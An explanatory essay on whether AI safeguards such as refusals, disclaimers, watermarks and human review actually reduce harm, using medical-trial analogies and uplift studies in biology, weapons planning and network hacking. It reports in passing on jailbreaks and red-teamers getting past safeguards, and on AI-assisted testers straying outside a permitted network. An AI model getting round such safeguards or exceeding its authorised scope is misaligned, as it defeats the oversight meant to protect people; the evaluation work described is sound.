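# Untested assumptions about AI safeguards

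## What has to be true for an AI safety measure to reduce harm?

An AI safeguard is any measure that a developer, a business or a government adds to an AI system, or to the way people use it, to reduce harm. The best-known AI systems are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Developers train these models to decline dangerous requests. They also filter users' messages and the models' replies, and display a warning near the chat window that answers may be wrong. Other safeguards work outside the model, such as having an employee review a machine's decision before it takes effect.

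The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents. It defined a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", which is a natural definition but assumes that the action works, and only observation can settle that. Whether a warning or a refusal reduces risk depends on how people respond to it, and the evidence on their responses is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) identified important gaps in knowledge about how well technical safeguards work in the real world. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still describes the evidence on risk management in general as limited.

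### Six beliefs about people

Some safeguards constrain what an AI system does on its own. Others work, if they work, by changing what people do, and each of these rests on a belief about human behaviour. Six such beliefs are widespread:

- Refusals reduce misuse: when an AI system declines a harmful request, the person who made it becomes less likely to do the harm.
- Disclaimers make users careful: people who read that an AI system may be wrong check its answers before acting on them.
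- AI labels weaken influence: people who learn that a text, an image or a chat partner is AI let it sway them less.
- Watermarks deter: people refrain from misusing AI output if a hidden signal in it lets a detector tell where it came from.
- Reminders and crisis messages protect distressed users: a notice that the chatbot is not human, or the number of a helpline, moves a person in distress towards safety.
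- Human reviewers catch errors: a person who checks an AI system's output before it takes effect notices the mistakes and corrects them.

Developers have reasons for these assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes refusal training as a way to keep users from drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities, and suggests that human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than automated filters. Bengio and colleagues place refusals and watermarks among several layers of defence, so that if one layer fails, another may work. But layering helps only to the extent that the individual layers affect behaviour.

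### From the measure to the harm

All six beliefs assume that the measure changes what the system outputs, that the output changes what a person does, and that this changes how much harm occurs.

A disclaimer under a chatbot's answer about a medicine reduces harm only if several conditions hold. It has to appear on the screen, and the reader has to notice it and call a pharmacist they would not otherwise have called. The answer also has to be wrong in a way that the pharmacist catches before anyone takes the wrong dose. The disclaimer has no effect if the reader has stopped noticing such lines, and if the answer was correct, the reader spends ten minutes on a call that doesn't prevent any harm.

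The links differ slightly between safeguards. A watermark alters the output invisibly, so it can deter only people who suspect it is there and expect trouble if someone finds it. Human review depends on the reviewer's behaviour, because the reviewer stands between the output and its effect.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) presents a related scheme with three layers of evaluation: a system's capability, its interaction with people, and its impact on society, the economy and the environment. In the paper's example of misinformation, a capability test can show how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether those errors deceive anyone depends on who reads the output and in what setting, and whether they harm public knowledge also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. Researchers can study these layers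 in any order, but the links of the causal chain follow one another, and a safeguard reduces harm only if every link holds.

### Where most evaluations stop

Most published evaluations cover only the first link. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023 and found that tests of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. The pattern has lasted. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test material with a scoring rule, and found that 68% rely on isolated exchanges of one message and one reply. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) and *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describe the field similarly.

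Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that when researchers recruit people for evaluations, it is usually to rate how harmful an output is and seldom to find out what someone could do with it. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving, typically ends once the model produces harmful content.

Company reports are similar. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, summarised the safeguards of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models by how the models responded to test prompts and how rarely they declined harmless ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may measure how accurately their filters classify content and how often they detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Some developers have begun to estimate how much risk remains with safeguards in place.

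Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is a sensible first step, because a refusal that never happens cannot change anyone's behaviour, and test prompts are quick to run and easy to repeat. But even this step is harder to measure than it looks. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared language models on their own with the same models inside software for scientific work. On its own, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the harmful requests and gave a harmful answer to 2.7%. Inside a program called DrugAgent, it explicitly refused only 8.7%, yet harmful answers also fell, to 1.3%. Judged by refusals alone, the model would have seemed much less safe inside DrugAgent. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) crossed five benchmarks with one another and found that the choice of scoring method changed the results more than the choice of prompts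 did.

The rates of rare harms are also hard to estimate from tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts should change one's estimate of a model's harm rate. If the possible rates are one in 100 and one in 200, this result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If they are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, it multiplies those odds by only 0.77, so someone who began at 50% for the higher rate would still be at about 43%.

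### Surrogate outcomes, counterfactuals and displacement

A surrogate outcome is something easy to measure that stands in for the harm one cares about. Doctors who want to prevent strokes may measure blood pressure, because it responds within weeks while strokes take years. Kaur adopts medicine's condition that a surrogate must predict the real outcome in the population in question. A refusal rate is a surrogate for misuse, and a toxicity score, which rates how offensive a text is, is a surrogate for the injury that readers suffer. Yu and colleagues point out that a fall in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm, since the scale has usually never been checked against real outcomes. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), one benchmark developer said it was generally unclear what a good or bad safety score means, and another feared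 that scores give companies a false sense of safety.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the safeguard. Suppose a chatbot shows a helpline number to 100 people in distress and ten of them call. If eight would have called anyway, the message accounts for two calls. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team reports rarely include a counterfactual comparison, such as what a motivated person could manage with an ordinary web search. Comparing an AI system with a world in which people have only other tools shows how much danger the system adds, but learning what a safeguard achieves requires comparing the system with and without the safeguard. A chatbot could add a good deal of danger while its refusals remove very little of it.

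Displacement occurs when blocked users get the same help from another tool, site or person. For example, a chatbot declines to write a threatening letter, and the user gets a different chatbot to write it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes hazards, which are possibilities of future harm, from harms that have happened. A developer can reduce the hazard in its own model while the harm continues, because a malicious user can switch to a model that lacks the protection.

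### How much misuse does a refusal prevent?

For refusals, displacement and the refusal rate combine in a simple formula:

share of attempts prevented = share refused × share of refused users who do not get equivalent help elsewhere

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot for harmful help once, and it refuses 900 of them. If 70% of those 900 get the help elsewhere, or 630 people, the refusals stop the other 270. A 90% refusal rate would then keep 27% of the people from getting harmful help.

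The formula also shows which improvements would help more. If the developer raises the refusal rate from 90% to 99% and 70% of refused users still succeed elsewhere, refusals prevent 297 attempts, a gain of 27. If the share who succeed elsewhere falls to 60% instead, with the refusal rate still at 90%, refusals prevent 360, a gain of 90. If all refused users succeed elsewhere, refusals prevent no attempts at any refusal rate.

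The formula is deliberately crude. It does not count people who never ask because they expect a refusal, so it may understate the benefit. It treats help found elsewhere as either equivalent or not, although a refused user may find something slower or worse. It also counts attempts, not all of which lead to harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only 20 of the 1,000 people would have gone on to hurt anyone. If all 20 were determined and found help elsewhere, refusals prevented 27% of the attempts but none of the harm. If all 20 acted on impulse and gave up at the first refusal, refusals prevented all of the harm. The truth depends on who the refused users are, which a refusal rate does not measure.

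The closest published relative of this calculation replaces the yes-or-no of "succeeds elsewhere" with time. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low:

1. The developer estimates how much harm novices would cause with no AI assistant available, given how long the work takes and how much time they are willing to spend.
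2. It estimates the same for an assistant without safeguards, which shortens the work.
3. Red-teamers try to get past the safeguards, and the time they need goes back on to the clock.
4. The developer works out how many novices would still persist, and subtracts the risk from the first step.

This adds the user's behaviour and a counterfactual to the argument. But how long a would-be attacker persists is still an estimate. The Frontier Model Forum says that in models of this type, the estimate may come from expert surveys or structured forecasting.

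### What different kinds of evidence can show

Testing the links after the first requires observing people. In a laboratory experiment, researchers might give volunteers a set of questions and an AI assistant, show a disclaimer to a random half, and count how often each half follows wrong advice. Because the disclaimer is assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to it. The effect may not hold outside the laboratory, because volunteers know they are being watched, have little to lose, and may see the warning only once, while real users may see it every day. Researchers studying misuse also cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they substitute harmless tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that performance on these tasks does not always predict what people do in real settings.

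A randomised trial in the field applies the same logic to real users. A company could show a crisis message to a random half of the users who mention self-harm, then compare what the two halves do over the following month. This is the strongest evidence that a measure changes real behaviour, at least in that product and at that time. But the company sees only its own logs, so a user who moves to a rival service looks the same as one who gave up. Serious harms are also rare. If a harm affected one user in 100,000 and the safeguard halved that rate, a trial with a million people in each half would have, on average, ten cases without the safeguard and five with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

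In a natural experiment, a rule or filter takes effect in one place or on one date, and researchers compare what follows with a place or period it did not affect. Such studies can cover whole populations and outcomes that no company records, and they can detect displacement if the data include the places users might go instead. But because the change is not assigned at random, a new model, a news story or a police campaign in the same month could produce the same pattern. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the argument that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

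An incident report documents a case in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. It can prove that harm can happen in a particular way, and it often details how a person bypassed or ignored a safeguard. Incident reports cannot show how common such cases are, because they do not count the uses that caused no harm, and a harm that a safeguard prevented leaves no report. Reports are also scarce, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as one reason it is difficult to assess how well current practices reduce risk.

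## When is a belief too obvious to need testing?

Trials of safeguards take time and money, and people sensibly act every day on beliefs that no trial has tested. A developer could therefore argue that some safeguards plainly work and that researchers should spend their effort elsewhere. Doctors have argued for decades about whether treatments that seem obviously effective need trials, and their usual example of something too obvious to test is the parachute.

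### The parachute argument

*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (Smith and Pell, 2003) is a mock research review published in the Christmas issue of the BMJ, a British medical journal. Smith and Pell searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They pointed out that parachutes sometimes fail or injure their users and that people have survived falls of more than 10,000 metres, so the case for parachutes was unproven by the strictest standards of medical evidence. They suggested that the most radical defenders of those standards volunteer for a trial in which each person would jump once with a parachute and once with a fake, without knowing which was which.

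Smith and Pell's serious conclusion is that common sense can stand in for a trial in exceptional circumstances. They also gave an example where it could not. In observational studies, women who took hormone replacement therapy had less heart disease, and some experts saw this as a reason to prescribe it widely. Randomised trials then showed that the therapy raised the risk of heart disease.

Fifteen years later, Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) reported a real trial in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They asked 92 people on aircraft whether they would jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack, assigned at random. Only 23 took part, most of them investigators on the study. They jumped from parked aircraft, from an average height of 0.6 metres, while the people who did not take part had been cruising at about 9,100 metres. No participant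 died or suffered a major injury, with or without a parachute, so by the trial's measure parachutes made no difference.

Four of the investigators explained the joke in *We jumped from planes without parachutes (and lived to tell the tale)* (The BMJ, 2018). When people already believe in a treatment, those who need it most will not risk going without it. A trial then enrols people at low risk, for whom the treatment can do little, and its result misleads anyone who applies it to people at higher risk. The investigators still wanted rigorous trials of new treatments before doctors adopt them widely.

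Few of the practices that doctors compare to parachutes resemble them. In 2018, Hayes and colleagues found 35 practices that authors citing Smith and Pell had likened to a parachute. Researchers had completed, begun or abandoned at least one randomised trial for 22 of these. The trials showed a clear benefit for six practices, counted against five and gave mixed results for another five, while the rest had stopped early or were still running. *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* repeated the exercise with articles from 2016 to 2020 and found trials for 14 of 21 practices. The trials contradicted the author's claim for seven practices, supported it for five and were mixed for two. The largest benefit came from a drug that raised the share of patients whose platelet counts responded from 3% to 47%. That gain of 44 percentage points is far smaller than a parachute's,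 which improves the chance of survival by nearly 100 points.

These counts probably understate how often the comparison to a parachute is fair, because nobody runs trials of practices whose benefit really is that obvious. The practices without trials in the 2018 count included emergency airway management, which few doctors would withhold at random. But for the practices that were tested, an expert's conviction that the benefit was obvious was a poor predictor of the result.

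### Obvious beliefs that failed

Heart attack survivors who develop extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die. Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). If the beats predict death and a drug removes them, it seems to follow that the drug saves lives.

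The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned each to a drug or a placebo. According to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Echt and colleagues counted 43 deaths from disturbed heart rhythm on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. Doctors who measured only the extra beats, a surrogate outcome, would have judged the treatment a success.

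CAST's investigators stopped both drugs and continued with a third. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they also changed the entry rules to attract patients at greater risk of serious rhythm problems. That change is one remedy for the problem that Yeh and colleagues satirised.

"Scared Straight", which tried to change behaviour, is a closer parallel to most AI safeguards than CAST, which tested a drug's effect on the body. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving teenagers brutal accounts of prison to frighten them away from crime. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 participants had stayed out of trouble for three months (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013, *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*). More than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme,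 which was cheap and fitted a common belief that toughness deters. But the documentary had no comparison group, so viewers could not tell how many of the 17 would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

Petrosino and colleagues found nine trials with 946 participants, run between 1967 and 1992, that compared prison visits with no programme. In the Cochrane edition of their review, they combined the seven trials that had usable official records of later offending and found that the visits multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30% of a group would have offended without a visit, this effect would raise that to about 42%. Leaving out the two trials with the most serious flaws did not change the estimate.

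The programmes continued despite these findings. In 2003 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to offer prison tours to students at risk of committing crimes. A later television series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, became the highest rated in its channel's history.

CAST and Scared Straight are famous because they failed, so they cannot show how common such failures are. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched more systematically for "medical reversals", established practices that prove no better in a randomised trial than an earlier or lesser one. They identified 396 among 3,017 articles reporting trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of the articles were about new practices, which could not count as reversals. Among the 1,644 on established practices, the share was about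 24%.

Even that figure does not mean that a quarter of medicine is useless, because researchers may prefer to test practices they already doubt, and editors may prefer surprising results. Some of the reversals are also uncertain. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of them, but the rest had only inconclusive reviews or none.

Several of the reversed practices were attempts to manage behaviour. In one weight-loss trial, people who received a wearable activity tracker lost 3.5 kg in two years, while people who recorded their own progress on a website lost 5.9 kg. In another trial, ten intensive care units required staff to wear gloves and gowns for every patient contact. Patients in those units picked up two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria about as often as patients in ten units that kept their usual practice.

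### Programmers who felt faster

If trials are slow, a developer might instead ask users whether a measure helps them. A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests that their answers could be wrong, although it tested a productivity tool and not a safeguard. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks they completed, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI.

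The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%. Screen recordings showed that with AI the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output.

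The slowdown applied to the tools of early 2025 and to programmers who knew large, complicated projects very well. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and more programmers (METR, 2026). It estimated that AI now cut the time by 18% for those who returned from the first trial, though the interval ran from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown. For new recruits, the estimated saving was 4%, and the interval again included a slowdown.

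METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because more programmers declined to take part when it meant doing some tasks without AI. The people who gain most from a tool are presumably the least willing to give it up, just as airline passengers would not jump without a parachute. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that AI likely sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data is "only very weak evidence" for how much.

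The first trial also found that sixteen professionals who used a product for many hours misjudged, on average, whether it had saved them time, even though they could watch a clock. This result does not depend on the quality of today's tools. People have less evidence when they judge a safeguard. A user who reads a warning and then avoids a mistake may never learn that they avoided one, and a company that blocks a request seldom learns what the person did next.

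### When testing can be skipped

Parachutes differ from these failures in three ways, which together suggest when a direct test is unnecessary.

Some effects are so large that nobody needs a control group to see them. Almost everyone who falls from a great height dies without a parachute and lives with one. Something similar can happen in medicine. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug for one type of rectal cancer, and whether results can be so impressive that a randomised trial is unnecessary. In a study of the drug without randomisation, the cancer became undetectable in all of the first 12 patients. Even when a very large effect makes randomisation unnecessary, somebody still has to treat patients and record what happens, as in this study.

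The causal chain is also short. A parachute slows the fall, and a slower fall is survivable. The belief that CAST tested had one more step, from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths, and that step failed.

It is also more obvious that a measure works when nobody adapts to it in a way that undoes it. Gravity, for example, pulls no harder on people who wear parachutes. But people do respond to measures aimed at them. Some do so deliberately, like a burglar who sees an alarm and tries the house next door. Others do so without noticing, like a driver who stops seeing a sign on the daily route to work.

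The six beliefs about AI safeguards do badly by these standards. The table lists what must happen after each measure is introduced and how people could adapt to it. These adaptations are possibilities, and evidence is needed to establish how common they are.

| Safeguard | What must happen next | How people could adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The user gives up, or finds only worse help | Rewording the request, or switching to another tool |
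| Disclaimer | The user reads it, checks the answer and catches an error | Ceasing to notice it |
| AI label | The reader notices it and gives the content less weight | Ignoring labels, or trusting unlabelled content more |
| Watermark | A would-be misuser knows of it and fears the consequences | Removing it, or using a model without one |
| Crisis message | A person in distress reads it, seeks help and gets it | Dismissing it, or avoiding the words that trigger it |
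| Human reviewer | The reviewer examines the output, spots the error and overrules the system | Approving by habit |

Most of these measures are also unlikely to have large effects, because many people would have come to no harm without them. Refusals come closest to being too obvious to need testing, because when a user gives up at the first one, there are few steps between the refusal and its effect, and the effect is complete. But we can't tell from common sense how many users give up and how many find the same help elsewhere.

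The belief that a safeguard works is more likely to be too obvious to need testing for some measures that constrain the AI system itself. If an AI system that sorts a person's e-mail has no access to their bank account, it cannot empty the account by mistake. An engineer should check that the system has no access, but does not need a trial on human volunteers to learn that blocking access prevents the mistake.

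### Acting before the evidence is in

Failing these tests is not a reason to withhold a safeguard until a trial is complete. *Parachute approach to evidence based medicine* (2006) argued that waiting for trials of public health measures can lead to hundreds of deaths, especially in poor countries, and that people should act first where the science is good. The argument is strongest when the danger is serious and the measure is cheap and easy to withdraw.

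AI policy has its own version of this dispute. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments that demand too much proof before regulating will systematically neglect some risks. They also point out that industries have called for more evidence in order to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry did in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry did in the 1980s. The AI companies that would be regulated also hold much of the relevant data, so a high standard of proof can give them a reason to keep it private.

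Bommasani and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, put more weight on grounding AI policy in scientific evidence. If lawmakers act on weak evidence, they may impose costs without reducing harm, or direct attention to the wrong risks. But both groups want policy to produce evidence as well as use it. Casper and colleagues make producing evidence the first goal of regulation, and Bommasani and colleagues favour measures such as more company disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers who test companies' models.

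Much of this dispute is about how sure a government must be that a danger exists, which is a separate question from whether a particular remedy works. Someone can think that AI poses grave risks, support regulation now, and still doubt that a line of text under a chatbot's answer will reduce them. An untested remedy is also not necessarily the cautious choice. The officials who sent teenagers to prison for a day were responding to a real problem, and on average they made it worse.

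Acting early and testing are compatible, but the order matters, because a measure everyone already has is hard to test. METR ran into this problem when programmers would no longer work without AI, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues observe that doctors are slow to abandon an established practice even after a trial has found evidence against it. If a law requires every chatbot in a country to start displaying a warning on the same day, researchers have no unwarned users in that country for comparison. If the law instead phases the warning in over six months, with services starting in random order, every user still gets it, and researchers can compare the services that have started with those that have not.

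## How much help does AI give to someone planning harm?

A refusal can prevent only the harm that the AI's help would have made possible. Suppose 1,000 people attempt some crime, and 50 would succeed using a search engine, while 60 would succeed with a chatbot's help. If the chatbot refused all of them and none found a substitute, the refusals would prevent 10 crimes, and the other 50 would still happen.

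Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other available resources, such as a search engine. Uplift limits how much refusals can achieve, so the question of uplift comes before any question about how refused users behave.

### How a trial measures uplift

In a typical uplift trial, researchers recruit people about as skilled as the attackers they are concerned about. They randomly assign half to use both AI and the internet and the other half to use only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. The task is either a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one or a written plan that nobody carries out.

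A trial run with the AI's safeguards off measures all the help that the safeguards could withhold, while a trial run with them on measures the help that still gets through. The difference between the two results is how much the safeguards reduce that help, at least for people who have no other AI to use.

Uplift can also look large or small depending on how researchers express it. In the example above, the chatbot multiplies the success rate by 1.2 but adds only one percentage point to it. Multiplying the percentage-point increase by the number of people who try gives the number of crimes that refusals could prevent.

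### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps novices in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

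The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, though any refusals trained into the models presumably remained. The trial therefore measured roughly how much help the filters could have blocked.

The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

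The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

Most of the other outcomes favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 most likely gave novices modest help with lab work.

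### Hard questions at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in work done entirely on a computer. Knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both research and harm. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, with backgrounds such as English literature or film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and not using it. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without. The longest task allowed 13 hours. Participants with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

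The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so participants with AI gave about three and a half times as many correct answers. Novices with AI beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that both groups took. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, for example, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices with only the internet.

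Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. That figure is weaker than it sounds, because the questions participants answered after each task did not ask about safeguards. Instead, the researchers used automated tools, including language models, to search written comments for signs of such difficulty, and found none for 89.6%. The same analysis identified AI refusals in the comments of 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of those without it. People without AI had no model to refuse them, so the tools probably misread some comments.

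The participants were also answering test questions, not asking for a weapon, and a well-designed safeguard might let many of them through. When the researchers gave one long virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. The participants' accuracy rose more than threefold while the safeguards were on, which is the better evidence that the safeguards left much of the help in place.

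### Why the two results differ

Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so progress in AI does not explain the gap, but the nature of the work probably does. In computer-based tasks, an AI model can often answer the question itself, and the participant only has to pass the answer on. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI.

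Someone in the lab still has to handle the equipment and judge by eye whether the cells look healthy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, starts from the premise that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group came to think that AI was helping them less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

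Mistakes also matter more in an experiment than in a test, because a wrong step early on can ruin all the work that follows, while a wrong answer loses only one mark. Models in the laboratory trial frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Hong and colleagues' main outcome counted only people who completed three demanding tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged over many separate questions, so partial help was much more likely to show up in Zhang and colleagues' result.

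AI may add less when people already have the right source. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the researchers gave all participants the key scientific paper at the start, whether or not they had AI. AI's advantage disappeared, with participants scoring 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. The researchers suspect this happened because nobody had to search for the paper.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, likewise suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. An attack would need both. Refusing to share knowledge can stop people who lack only knowledge, but makes little difference to those who would have failed at the laboratory work anyway.

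### What trials of other models have found

The models in both studies are now well behind the best available, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Uplift in planning appears to have grown since the first trials. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a small exercise with models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant improvement in plans for biological attacks. By December 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

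Transformer also quotes the institute's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. But this counts as uplift only to the extent that novices fail without AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, although the researchers had expected novices to find the task difficult.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested how much an unreleased model helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They had 527 people with little scientific training write attack plans. Some used AI, some used only a search engine, and others wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The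 team counted the AI's help as material only if some aspect of the plans improved by at least a tenth of its scoring range, and the improvement was statistically significant, both in plans written with AI and in those revised with it.

Only the radiological plans met that standard. Yet the share of the model's instructions that experts judged to be at expert level ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. A test of the model's output alone would have suggested a danger in all four fields, but the comparison with a search engine confirmed it only in the radiological one.

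Amazon then gave the model extra training against the radiological requests and updated its filters. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Together, the two tests come close to measuring uplift with and without the safeguards. But a model below the thresholds can still provide some uplift, and the experts were estimating the chances of plans nobody had tried to carry out.

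In small trials, one person can decide the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 20 participants had five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus, using either an early version of the Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. One participant contributed about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score. Beam's developers concluded that neither model materially helps novices. However, no group worked with the internet alone, so the trial could compare the models only with each other. That comparison can help show whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from a model people can already use, but it can't show how much either model helps beyond what a search engine provides.

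Developers also use tests other than trials. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, but considered this much less clear than for earlier models. If Anthropic is right, the trials of novices miss part of the danger, because they leave out people who already have the laboratory and the skill to use a model's answers.

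### Breaking into a test network

Hacking trials can come closer to the real activity because researchers can let people attack a test network and record how far they get. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system and find its weaknesses. They paired participants mainly by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair access to AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the network. The AI was Claude Code, a programming tool, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers chose this combination partly because it seldom interrupts authorised testing for safety reasons, so participants probably lost little help to refusals.

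Participants with AI averaged 65.95 points for the weaknesses they found, compared with 26.75 for those without, and the person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI (65%) found weaknesses inside the internal network, which they could not reach directly from outside, compared with three of the 20 without AI (15%). Refusals would have stopped about 50 of every 100 attempts by people like these if they had removed all of AI's help at this step and nobody had found a substitute.

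The participants' own skill still mattered. The same AI working alone scored 76, above either group's average, but never got into the internal network. The highest score, 158, came from a person without AI. The AI also seems to have made people less careful about staying within the permitted area, since 15 of the 20 participants who used it attacked or scanned systems outside that area, compared with two of the 20 who did not.

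These results may not apply to amateurs. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* covers that group with a randomised trial of 157 people. UK AISI commissioned the trial because little was known about attackers below expert level. Getting into a network is also only a step towards theft or extortion. Neither trial covers fraud, where AI may help more by letting one person write to thousands of victims than by teaching a criminal something new.

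### From uplift to a level of risk

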